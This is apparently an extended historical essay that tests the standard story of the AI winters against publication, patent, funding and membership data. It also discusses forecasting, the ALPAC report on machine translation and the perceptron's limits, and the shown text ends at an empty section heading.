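# AI Winters in the Record: What Publications, Funding and Hiring Show, and What It Means for Forecasting

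## The story of the AI winters and how to test it

An AI winter is a period in which, by the usual account, funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fell sharply. Most histories of the field describe two, conventionally dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, though some historians extend the second to about 2010. Both followed booms, and people who doubt the present boom often cite them as precedents.

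*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) tells roughly the standard story. AI began as a discipline at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Its early programs reasoned by logic and could not handle the complexity of real problems. Disappointment set in, and a critical report by the British mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 marks the start of the first winter; most accounts add cuts at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Hope returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules their builders wrote after interviewing human specialists. Companies bought them, along with special computers to run them, but found that the programs were expensive to maintain and unreliable on cases their rules barely covered, and the second winter followed. Researchers turned to methods that learn from data, and in 2012 a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting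 many numerical weights until its outputs fit its examples) beat every rival in an image-recognition contest. The present boom grew from that result.

Historians date the winters quite differently. Muehlhauser (2016), who compared several histories for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body, found that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", a period that covers nearly all of the first winter. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook, place their "dose of reality" in 1966 to 1973, before that winter starts. In two Communications of the ACM articles, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field grew steadily through the 1970s (*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*) and that the one real winter began in the late 1980s and lasted two decades (*How the AI Boom Went Bust*). Specialists disagree about whether the late 1970s were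 a collapse or a boom, probably because they are measuring different things.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" came from within the field, near the peak of the expert systems boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel that Drew McDermott of Yale introduced at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years, and he outlined a worst case for the next five. In it, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build intelligent computers, would make no progress. Every start-up would fail, large firms such as Texas Instruments would lose interest, and a backlash would cut off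 funding for the whole field. "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else," he added. He said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. McDermott thought that both this outcome and a milder version were unlikely.

The other speakers disagreed about whether an AI winter could happen, and how. Roger Schank, also of Yale, dismissed the press as irrelevant and worried about big business. He said large companies had filled their AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and company presidents to then complain to the top of the Defense Department. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some suppliers to fail but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed the best-known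 commercial expert system, doubted that a winter would come. He thought buyers whose hopes had been too high would become better informed and keep buying. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State thought there might be an "AI dusk" instead.

Later writers often credit the phrase to Schank and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, as do the encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) and the Making Science Public blog post *AI winter and AI bubble* (2025). The transcript does not support this. Minsky was not on the panel, and Drew McDermott, who introduced the phrase there, attributed it only to "some". The blog post also reports a search of English-language news in the Nexis database, which found that the phrase began to spread only around 2015, with a first peak in 2016 and a bigger one from 2022. Few newspaper readers in the 1990s would have seen it. Haigh thinks the habit of calling the 1970s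 a winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history.

### Three claims in one word

McDermott's worst case already combined several different events: a programme fails, companies close, the money stops, and researchers rename their projects. The renaming doesn't fit well with the rest, because researchers can only rename projects that still exist. Senator also combines different events, describing winters as times when research funding dries up, proposals avoid the term AI, industry stops investing, and articles appear about why the technology failed.

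Such a description can mean at least three things. One is that the field shrank, with fewer people doing less work with less money. A weaker claim is that it grew more slowly than before, or more slowly than neighbouring fields, without getting smaller. A third is that only the name and reputation of AI suffered, while the same people did the same work under other headings. The table lists what a historian should expect to find in each case.

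| | The field shrank | It lost ground | Only the name suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The number falls, whatever the authors call the work | The number rises more slowly, or falls as a share of all papers | Papers labelled "AI" fall; papers on the same methods do not |
| Money | Falls after adjustment for inflation | Rises, but by less than before or less than in other fields | Moves to budget lines with other names |
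| People | Fewer researchers and students | More of them, but fewer in proportion to computer science | The same people, in other societies and conferences |
| Use of the term | Falls | Levels off, or falls relative to other terms | Falls sharply |
| Technical performance | Improvement slows, perhaps after some years | Improvement continues, perhaps more slowly | Improvement continues as before |

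Talk about AI should drop whether the field shrinks or only the term becomes unpopular, so the term's popularity, though the easiest thing to chart, is poor evidence of which happened. Performance is better evidence but not decisive, because cheaper computers can improve results even while researchers leave. Different claims can also be true in different countries. Public funding could dry up in Britain while the number of researchers grew in the United States.

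### What the measures miss

The publication count is the number of papers classified as AI in a year, and the publication share is that number as a percentage of all papers, or of all papers in one discipline. Both depend heavily on who classifies the papers. Relabelling, which means continuing the same work under another name when "AI" is out of favour, lowers both. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, gives several cases. Vendors who had sold rule-based programs as expert systems in the 1980s sold the same basic idea as "business logic" in the 1990s. Neural network specialists preferred to call their work machine learning. DARPA treated speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, while IBM did not consider its own speech recognition research to be AI. In the last few years, by contrast, people have stretched "artificial intelligence" to cover the neural network research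 that once avoided the term, so a count based on the label will exaggerate both the slump and the recovery.

Historians who build such a count today usually search for keywords, and they tend to choose words that matter now. This can miss many relevant papers, as Senator's tallies from the AAAI's own conferences show. In 1982, during the expert systems boom, 23 papers described applications, but only four had the word "expert" in the title. A title search for "large language model" or its abbreviation finds 264 papers at the 2025 conference, 72 in 2024, two in 2023, one in 2022 and none before that. Gaps in the conference schedule can also distort a count. The AAAI held no conference in 1981 or 1985, because the main international meeting was in North America in those years, so an annual count from its proceedings falls to zero twice in the middle of a boom.

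Databases add another bias. If the compilers cover recent journals more fully than old ones, the count will rise even if the amount of research doesn't, and if they fill gaps faster in one discipline than in another, the share will change too. Conference papers, laboratory memos and work in languages other than English are the most likely to be missing. The language gap matters to the story of the second winter because English-language histories have mostly treated AI as Anglo-American, while AI publications and funding in South Korea, as Haigh points out, rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

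Funding figures are less reliable evidence than they appear. Budgets need to be converted into constant dollars, which adjusts for inflation, before years can be compared. If prices rise at 7 per cent a year, an agency that holds its AI budget at $10 million will be buying about half as much research after ten years, though its accounts show no cut. It is also hard to separate AI spending from other computing spending. In the 1960s DARPA paid for whole computing laboratories, such as Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which included Minsky's AI group. Government grant figures also leave out corporate spending, which Senator puts at around $1 billion in 1985 alone.

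Papers appear after the grants that pay for them, but the length of the lag is uncertain. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, reports an argument by the computer scientist James Hendler that the American cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have their effect, because projects with approved funding continued to completion. If that is right, the effect of a cut in 1974 would show in the literature between 1979 and 1984, and a rising number of papers in the late 1970s would not prove the cut harmless. But with a lag this long and imprecise, a historian can match almost any dip to some earlier cut. Hendler himself uses the cuts of the 1970s to help explain the winter of the 1980s.

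Counts of people are also an imprecise measure of the field. SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), once described the American field in its bulletin as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a diffuse set of people in other specialities who thought AI might be relevant to them. Thousands of people in that last group can join a society during a boom and leave afterwards without any research posts disappearing. Members can also move between societies. The AAAI, founded in 1979, eventually replaced SIGART as the hub of the field, so a later fall in SIGART's membership need not mean that anyone gave up AI.

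Haigh tracks use of the term "artificial intelligence" with Google's Ngram viewer, which charts how often a phrase occurs in a large body of English text. Mentions rose through the 1970s, shot up in the 1980s, and by 2010 had fallen to less than a third of their peak. The chart is a fair record of how much people wrote about AI under that name, but it doesn't distinguish praise from mockery, and it leaves out writers who had switched to another term.

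Measured performance would be the best evidence about the technology itself, but researchers scored few tasks in the same way for decades. Even where they did, as in chess, improvement may have come as much from faster machines as from better ideas, and it is a weak guide to progress in fields that had no comparable test.

Much of the standard story rests on memory. DARPA gave its large, informal contracts to only a few institutions, chiefly MIT, Stanford and later Carnegie Mellon. Haigh observes that researchers at those places felt any cuts most, and that they and their graduates were also the most likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs. Meanwhile, SIGART's membership almost tripled between 1973 and 1978. These are good reasons to distrust an insider's account of the whole field, though the bias is not uniform. Nilsson, who worked near the centre of the field at the Stanford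 Research Institute, remembered boomtimes.

### One series, three stories

Even a perfect count of papers would leave room for argument, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI researchers publish 1,000 papers in the first year, and their output grows by 10 per cent a year for ten years, then by 5 per cent a year for another ten. Computer science as a whole starts at 20,000 papers and grows by 8 per cent a year throughout.

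| Year | AI papers | Growth in the preceding decade | All computer science papers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 20,000 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2,594 | 10% a year | 43,178 | 6.0% |
| 20 | 4,225 | 5% a year | 93,219 | 4.5% |

Three historians could describe the second decade differently and all be right. One could say that there was no winter, since AI researchers published 63 per cent more papers at the end of the decade than at its start. Another could say that the growth rate halved, and a third that AI's share of computer science fell by a quarter. The slowdown would be hard to see on an ordinary linear graph, because the field added about 1,600 papers in each decade.

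If 40 per cent of authors in year 20 drop the term "AI", a keyword search finds 2,535 papers, slightly fewer than ten years earlier. The field appears to have shrunk, although it never stopped growing.

### Why forecasters care

Muehlhauser did his study because he had encountered the argument that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI and that today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what rose and fell in the earlier cycles.

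Suppose progress itself is cyclical, so that some measure of performance doubles every year through a six-year boom, stands still through a six-year winter, and then starts doubling again. A forecaster who extrapolates from the first boom would expect ten doublings to take ten years, but they would take sixteen. In this case a discount on current trends is justified, and the historical record gives some idea of its size. If newspapers and investors lose interest but performance keeps doubling every year, the ten-year forecast is right and a discount would make it worse. In an intermediate case, funding falls but results keep coming for a while. The right discount then depends on how heavily progress relies on funding.

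The two booms were also less alike than the word "again" suggests. Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercial expert systems. The failure of the second boom is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. Even at the end of the earlier period, opinion was more mixed than the famous quotations imply. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level systems within 20 years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

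Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the metaphor itself, arguing that AI is a bundle of applications that kept developing through the supposed winters, and that calling a slump a winter implies it will recur like a season. Anyone who wants to apply the discount has to show that progress, and not only enthusiasm, slowed in the earlier busts, and that the causes of the slowdown still exist.

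## Sixty years of publication counts

The broadest count of AI papers covers both winters. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (2023), Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, counted AI papers published from 1960 to 2021. They started with 224 million scholarly records from The Lens, an open database that pools records from several others, and kept the 137 million that were peer-reviewed books, chapters, articles or conference papers. They then searched the titles, abstracts and keywords for 214 phrases that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) associates with AI. They found at least one phrase in 3,126,436 papers, which they counted as AI papers.

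These AI papers made up 0.02 per cent of all papers in 1960 and stayed below 1 per cent until 1995. The share reached 3 per cent in 2017 and 5.3 per cent in 2021. The number of AI papers grew by an average of 17 per cent a year up to 2016 and by 26 per cent a year after that, so more than half of the 3.1 million appeared in the last five years. The recent figures are so much larger that almost nothing before 2000, including both winters, is visible on an ordinary graph of these numbers.

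Hajkowicz and colleagues also tracked how far AI spread across research fields, using a standard scheme that sorts journals into 333 of them. In 1960 AI papers appeared in 48 fields, or 14 per cent. The share was over half by 1972, over 80 per cent by 1986 and over 98 per cent by 2021. AI kept spreading through the first winter, but this is weak evidence of its health, since a single paper is enough to count a field. A better measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it would be 0 if every field published the same number of AI papers and 1 if a single field published them all. It fell from 0.91 in 1960 to 0.72 in 1980 and has stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 since, partly because computer scientists increased their AI output faster than researchers in other fields.

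### Computer science, decade by decade

The most useful figures for testing whether the AI winters appear in publication data are in a table of publication shares for 26 broad disciplines. It gives computer science's share for 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2021. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Decade | AI's share of computer science papers | Change in percentage points | Growth of the share per year |
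|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 3.7% to 1.9% | −1.8 | −6.4% |
| 1980–1990 | 1.9% to 6.9% | +5.0 | +13.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 6.9% to 12.4% | +5.5 | +6.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 12.4% to 16.0% | +3.6 | +2.6% |
| 2010–2020 | 16.0% to 22.7% | +6.7 | +3.6% |

The share halved over the decade of the first winter and nearly doubled over the decade of the second. This is roughly the reverse of Haigh's account, in which AI was healthy in the 1970s and the real collapse came at the end of the 1980s.

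The table supports the claim that AI lost ground within computer science in the 1970s, but not that researchers wrote fewer AI papers. The number of AI papers still rose if computer science as a whole grew by more than 6.9 per cent a year, which is quite possible for a young discipline that was adding new specialities. SIGART's membership was also growing quickly at the time. AI's share was lower in 1980 than in 1970 in only three of the 26 disciplines: computer science, decision sciences (2.3 to 1.4 per cent) and chemical engineering (0.1 to 0.0, which may be only rounding). It rose in twelve, including mathematics, engineering and psychology, and was unchanged to one decimal place in the other eleven.

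The table is good evidence that AI publishing did not shrink over the 1990s as a whole. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 6.9 to 12.4 per cent, so the number of AI papers could have fallen only if total output in computer science had dropped by more than 44 per cent. Whether AI lost momentum depends on the measure. Its share rose by 5.5 percentage points in the 1990s, slightly more than the 5.0 points it gained in the boom decade before, but the share's growth rate fell from about 14 per cent a year to about 6.

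AI's share of the discipline's papers could not have kept growing indefinitely at its 1980s pace, which would have taken it to 25 per cent in 2000 and 91 per cent in 2010. But the 100 per cent ceiling explains little of the slowdown in the 1990s, when over 85 per cent of papers were still on other subjects. The ratio of AI papers to non-AI papers has no upper limit, and its growth still halved, from about 14 per cent a year to about 7.

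Proportional growth does not fit the usual dates neatly, though. By that measure the slowest decade after the 1970s was the 2000s, which agrees with historians who extend the second winter to about 2010. But growth was slower still from 2010 to 2015, when AI's share rose from 16.0 per cent to 17.1 per cent, or 1.3 per cent a year. Neural networks were starting to win contests in those years, so treating slower proportional growth as the mark of a winter would place the worst one since the 1970s at the beginning of the present boom.

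The 1990s look better in some other disciplines. AI's share of publications rose in 25 of the 26 disciplines during that decade, as many as during the 1980s. In mathematics it went from 0.8 per cent in 1980 to 1.9 in 1990 and 4.9 in 2000, and in decision sciences from 1.4 to 2.1 to 4.5. In both, the share grew faster in the 1990s than in the 1980s, whether measured in percentage points or proportionally. One would expect this pattern if AI researchers were moving towards statistical methods, or publishing under other names in other fields' journals, while the term "AI" was out of favour.

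### Can the table hide a winter?

Hajkowicz and colleagues use their data to argue that another winter is not imminent, because the present surge is much larger and broader than earlier ones. They take the dates of the past winters and the usual explanation for them from earlier histories, and never compare the winter years with their own data.

The table would be too coarse for such a test anyway, because its early points are ten years apart. The second winter falls on both sides of the 1990 figure. If AI's share of computer science had fallen from 6.9 per cent in 1990 to 6.0 per cent in 1993, it could still have reached 12.4 per cent in 2000 by growing at 11 per cent a year, which is slower than its pace in the 1980s. A real slump of three or four years could therefore be missing from the table. The table does show a fall between 1970 and 1980, but it may have happened before 1974, in which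 case the cuts of the first winter did not cause it. If Hendler is right that cuts take five to ten years to work through, much of their effect would come after 1980, when the share was rising fast.

Early records are also thin. If the database held 1,000 computer science papers for 1970 (an invented but not absurd figure), 3.7 per cent would be 37 papers. Without a single volume of conference proceedings containing 20 AI papers, the share would be 1.7 per cent, and the whole gap between 1970 and 1980 would disappear. The similar fall in decision sciences makes a fluke only slightly less likely, because one journal can belong to several fields and the same papers may appear in both.

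Missing abstracts could distort the later figures. Older records often contain little more than a title, which gives a phrase search less text to match. Suppose the search finds 50 per cent of AI papers from the title alone and 90 per cent when there is an abstract, and that the proportion of records with abstracts rises from half in 1990 to nine-tenths in 2000. The search would then find 70 per cent of AI papers in 1990 and 86 per cent in 2000, so AI's share of publications would appear to grow by 23 per cent even if it had not changed. The measured rise in the 1990s was 80 per cent, and most of it would remain after correcting for an error of this size, but the figures probably overstate growth before 2000 somewhat.

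### Which words count as AI

The choice of phrases may matter more than any of this. The OECD's analysts started from papers that the Scopus database already classed as AI, extracted typical phrases with text-mining software, and had a panel of experts from business and universities check the list. They published the list in 2020, so it reflects what AI meant in the late 2010s and includes detailed vocabulary from pattern recognition and computer vision, fields whose practitioners often did not call their work AI.

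Keyword searches for AI patents can include general statistical methods. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) reprints the keywords that two intellectual property offices use to find AI. The list includes "logistic regression", "clustering" and "predictive model" alongside "expert system" and "neural network". A 1975 statistics paper on logistic regression would match this list, although the statistician who wrote it would not have considered it artificial intelligence.

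A list of phrases chosen afterwards is very useful for studying the winters because it largely undoes relabelling. A paper on pattern recognition counts whether or not its author was willing to write "AI". But such a list favours the forerunners of today's methods over approaches that died out. A 1986 paper about a rule-based program for diagnosing faults in locomotives may contain no phrase that an analyst in 2020 thought worth including. If the list misses many such papers, it understates the expert systems boom and any fall that followed. The steady rise in the 1990s might then describe machine learning and related fields, while the counts missed a decline in a different kind of AI research.

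Specialists who draw up such lists don't agree closely on the words. Hajkowicz and colleagues compared the OECD phrases with those in the search strategy that Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) built for the same purpose in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*. Of the 214 OECD phrases, 25 had an exact match in the other list, 76 a possible match and 113 none.

The choice of database and the method of identifying AI papers have a large effect on how many are counted. *Oil & Water?* (2024) used its own vocabulary to measure the proportion of papers in 20 fields that engage with AI. Stanford University has published several counts in its annual survey of the field. AI Index (2021) used Scopus, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used the open database OpenAlex, with software that assigns papers to topics rather than searching for fixed phrases.

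| Count | Papers it is a share of | Year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | All peer-reviewed papers | 2019 | 3.8% |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | All peer-reviewed papers | 2021 | 5.3% |
| *Oil & Water?* | Papers in 20 fields | 2022 | Nearly 9% |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | Computer science | 2021 | 25.7% |
| Stanford HAI | Computer science | 2024 | 40.9% |

The figures are for different years, so real growth explains some of these differences, but surely not all of them. AI's share of computer science did not rise from a quarter to two-fifths in three years while the number of AI papers was growing at a moderate rate. Joining the end of one series to the start of another would be a mistake.

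The sources agree more closely on trends than on levels. *Oil & Water?* reports that AI's share grew by 1,293 per cent between 1985 and 2022, which implies a starting share of about 0.6 per cent. This is compatible with Hajkowicz and colleagues' finding that AI stayed below 1 per cent until 1995. The Scopus series rose from 0.82 per cent in 2000 to 3.8 per cent in 2019, which is fairly close to the path they found.

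*Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) makes a more formal comparison using patents. It took four ways of identifying AI patents (by keywords, by links to scientific papers, and by the methods of two patent authorities) and compared their yearly growth from 1990 to 2019. Statistical tests on each pair found no significant difference, either over the whole period or within the 1990s. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the 1990s supply only ten annual figures, too few for a test to detect anything but a large gap. All four methods are also modern, so they could all miss the same AI work from the 1980s.

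### Papers and patents since 1960

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2019), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, also counted back to 1960 and found 1.6 million AI papers in Scopus and nearly 340,000 patent families up to 2018. It counted applications in different countries for the same invention as one patent family.

WIPO's report includes a box on the history of AI that gives both winters with their usual dates and causes. But its chapter on the data concludes that interest in the field "has grown constantly since the early 1980s", a period that includes the whole second winter. The report does not address the discrepancy. Both passages can be true if funding and reputation fell while publishing did not.

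The count is more informative when broken down by technique. Papers on logic programming, the heading under which WIPO puts expert systems, went from 208 in 1982 to 2,986 in 1985. Better indexing may explain part of this fourteenfold increase, but the timing fits the boom. Machine learning first passed 200 papers a year in 1985. Fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with statements that are only partly true, passed the same mark around 1991, in the middle of the supposed winter. So while expert systems were losing their commercial backers, new lines of research were starting up that could keep the total rising.

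WIPO's growth rates also suggest that paper counts are a poor guide to enthusiasm for a field. AI papers increased by about 8 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001 and by 18 per cent a year from 2002 to 2007, when few people outside the field talked about AI. Growth dropped to 5.6 per cent a year from 2012 to 2017, the start of the biggest boom in the field's history, as companies rushed into deep learning (neural networks with many layers). This is consistent with results from another database, searched with different terms, in which AI's share of computer science barely grew between 2010 and 2015.

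WIPO estimates that the boom in AI patents came about ten years after the boom in papers. Published AI patent families grew by about 8 per cent a year from 2006 to 2011 and by 28 per cent a year from 2012 to 2017, rising from 12,473 in 2011 to 55,660 in 2017. The ratio of papers to patents fell from eight to one in 2010 to about three to one by the mid-2010s. Companies file most of the patents, so patents follow commercial interest more closely than papers do and might be a better way to detect a commercial winter. But the numbers before the late 1980s are small, and a lag of several years makes it hard to tie a change in filings to any particular event.

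An older count gives weak support to the picture of steady growth. *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (Li, Liu and Deng, 2013) searched the library of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and reported that output had risen exponentially since 1940, "not much affected by the events". The paper is an unfinished draft, and its query was so wide that it returned 610,051 papers, a sixth of the library. Its formula cannot be right, because it has output multiplying by 2.7 every year. The curve fits closely, with an R-squared of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98 per cent of the variation between years. But almost all of that variation comes from recent years with tens of thousands of papers, so a drop from 300 papers to 200 in the 1970s would hardly change the figure.

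### Looking for a break in the trend

A structural break test is a way to search for winters without assuming their dates. It splits a series at different years and checks whether separate trends for each part fit much better than a single trend. If the winters changed the course of AI research, the test should find breaks near 1974 or 1987.

Guidetti and colleagues applied the Bai–Perron test, which can find several structural breaks at once, to patents from 1980 to 2018, including 257,680 AI patent families. For AI patents, they found breaks in 2000 and 2015 for the United States, 2015 for China, 2014 for Europe, and 2011 and 2015 for Japan. None falls between 1987 and 1993. The American break in 2000 was probably an acceleration, since the US share of AI filings began to rise around then.

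Their results by type of technology are less clear. The text reports breaks in 1988 and 1991 for traditional robots, meaning those that follow fixed programs, and none that early for AI, but the table's headings assign the same dates to AI. The text is probably right, since its discussion is consistent and the abstract also puts most breaks after 2010. The conflict matters because a second AI winter would be expected to show up around 1988 and 1991. Even if those breaks were in AI, they would show only that the trend changed in some classes of patent, not that it turned down.

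The available test for breaks in AI publishing starts in 2000, too late to cover the earlier AI winters. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) found breaks in each country's share of the world's AI papers, in 2012 for China, the European Union and India, and in 2006 for the United States and Japan. China's break came during a decline that lasted from a first peak in 2009 until 2016, so a break need not mark the start of growth, even when it coincides with the rise of deep learning. An obvious next step would be to run the Bai–Perron test on the yearly data behind the count from The Lens, testing the number of AI papers and their share separately.

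### The latest totals

In the most recent count, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found about 258,000 English-language AI papers in computer science for 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. The number grew by nearly 9 per cent a year on average, but by only 6.3 per cent in 2024. AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024. The 2024 total was 8.2 per cent higher than the previous year's, and China accounted for 74 per cent of it.

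A historian with only these counts might suspect that the boom was fading in 2024, though nobody would call that year a winter. One reason is that companies now do much of the leading work and publish little of it. Where Stanford HAI could identify the kind of institution behind a paper, universities accounted for 68 per cent of the 2024 total and industry for 11 per cent. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number from industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while industry's share of notable new models continued to grow. If companies cut their AI research sharply, the effect on the total number of papers could be too small to notice, at least at first. Paper counts are a much poorer gauge of the whole field now than in 1975, when they were a reasonable one because universities and public laboratories did most of the research.

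## Machine translation and neural networks: two fields that lost their backers in the 1960s

The number of AI papers can rise while one branch of the field loses its funding and most of its researchers. This happened to two branches in the 1960s, years before the conventional start of the first AI winter. American agencies stopped paying for most research on machine translation, the automatic translation of one human language into another, and the leading neural network groups ran short of funds or gave up. Most of the projects that historians name had stopped or changed direction before the publication usually blamed for ending them. For machine translation, that publication is a 1966 committee report, and for neural networks it is a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

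### What the ALPAC committee concluded

By 1964 American agencies had been paying for machine translation for about a decade, mostly from Russian into English, and were worried about the lack of progress. In April of that year, a joint group that coordinated the work for the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The committee published its report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966, with 34 pages of text and 20 appendices.

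John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, reviewed the committee's report in detail for its thirtieth anniversary. His paper *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) explains that the committee first decided what would justify the spending. An agency could support research because it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or because it promised cheaper, better or badly needed translations. The committee judged machine translation only by the second standard, and considered only the needs of American officials and scientists who read Russian documents.

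By that standard, the case for machine translation was weak. No government translator posts were vacant, and one federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. Human translation cost between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. Unedited machine output saved most of that, but the committee assumed that people would take twice as long to read it, so the saving shrank with each additional reader and disappeared at about 20. This implies that unedited machine output was cheaper for documents with only a few readers, and the committee itself complained that some of the translated Russian journals had very low circulations.

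The committee defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text without human editing. Under this definition, it concluded that nobody had ever machine-translated a general scientific text and that nobody would soon. It counted the editing stage at Georgetown University and at the Air Force as proof of failure. Yet when it asked 22 translators to correct machine output, eight found this harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference.

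Hutchins also objects to comparing the output of four then-current systems with the results of a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM. The 1954 translations read better, which made the field seem to have gone backwards. But the 1954 program handled only a small set of sentences chosen by its builders, while the later systems, two of them still prototypes, had to translate whatever text they were given. Hutchins does agree with the committee that the later systems' translations were poor and the return on the money was low.

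The committee still wanted support for basic research in linguistics, and for dictionaries and other aids for human translators. In a covering letter, Pierce asked the National Science Foundation to fund computational linguistics on a fairly large scale, because small experiments had misled people before.

### The money and the projects

The committee's most quoted figure is the roughly $20 million that the government had spent on machine translation and related subjects in ten years. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received only $12–13 million. About $1.6 million of the difference paid for conferences, the committee's own expenses, a group in Cambridge, England, and linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania. The rest, between $5 million and $6.5 million, is less certain because it depends on his estimate that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's grants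 went on developing computer equipment. If he is right, the research programme that ended was much smaller than the usual account implies.

He also gives dates for six American university projects.

| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| University of Washington | Ended in 1962 |
| University of Michigan | Ended in 1962 |
| Georgetown University | No funding after 1963 |
| Harvard University | Ended in 1964 |
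| Wayne State University | Continued until 1972 |
| University of Texas | Continued until 1975; revived in 1978 with money from Siemens |

Four of the six projects had stopped or lost their funding before the committee reported, three of them before it first met. The list leaves out projects at companies and some universities, so it can't show what proportion survived. But it suggests that the sponsors were already losing patience, and that the committee made permanent a retreat that had begun without it. The committee's main effect may have been on the field's reputation. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards, an interest in machine translation was something to keep quiet about.

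Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that American research on machine translation virtually ended for more than a decade. His anniversary article says that substantial government funding stopped for about twenty years. He gives no count of papers, so the size of the fall in published work is unknown.

Research continued in other countries, where people had different reasons to want translations. Canada has two official languages, and a group at the University of Montreal built Météo, which was translating public weather forecasts from English into French by the late 1970s. It worked partly because weather forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same sentence patterns. Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, used the Georgetown system in Italy from 1963.

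Private firms also continued the American work. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962, founded a company and developed a system that led to Systran. The US Air Force adopted Systran in 1970, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. So the American military was still buying machine translation when the government had almost stopped funding research on it. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates the revival of research to the 1980s.

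The field was vulnerable partly because it had so few customers. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that early AI researchers in general relied on a handful of sponsors, because they had produced little that a company would buy. A group with one military sponsor could lose all its funding when a single office decided to withdraw support.

### What a perceptron can't do

The perceptron was the best-known neural network of the period. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, described it in 1958, and the US Navy's research office paid for a hardware version, the Mark I. It had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Fixed wiring carried signals from the sensors to the intermediate units, each of which had at most 40 incoming connections. The connections from the intermediate units to the output units had adjustable strengths, called weights.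 An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by its weight, added up the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, electric motors changed the weights a little. Rosenblatt's group proved that if some set of weights would give the right answers, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

No such weights exist for some tasks. The standard example is exclusive-or, which means "one or the other, but not both". Suppose a single output unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t*. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, the unit computes "and", because it fires only when both inputs are on. Exclusive-or requires the following.

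| First input | Second input | Unit should | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Stay off | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | Fire | *a* > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | Fire | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | Stay off | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the last row, so no amount of training can find values of *a*, *b* and *t* that satisfy every condition.

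Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The extra unit computes "and" and connects to the output with a weight of −2, while *a* and *b* each connect to the output with a weight of 1. If the output's threshold is 0.5, it fires when only one input is on. When both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output doesn't fire.

Minsky and Papert, both at MIT, proved much more general results in their book, *Perceptrons*. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether an odd or even number of sensors are on. They showed that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every sensor. The Mark I had 400 sensors and at most 40 connections per unit, so it could never compute parity across all its sensors. They found a similar obstacle to telling whether a figure is all in one piece. These proofs applied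 to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. They offered no proofs about networks with more layers, only their intuition that further work would probably be fruitless.

### Did the book end the funding?

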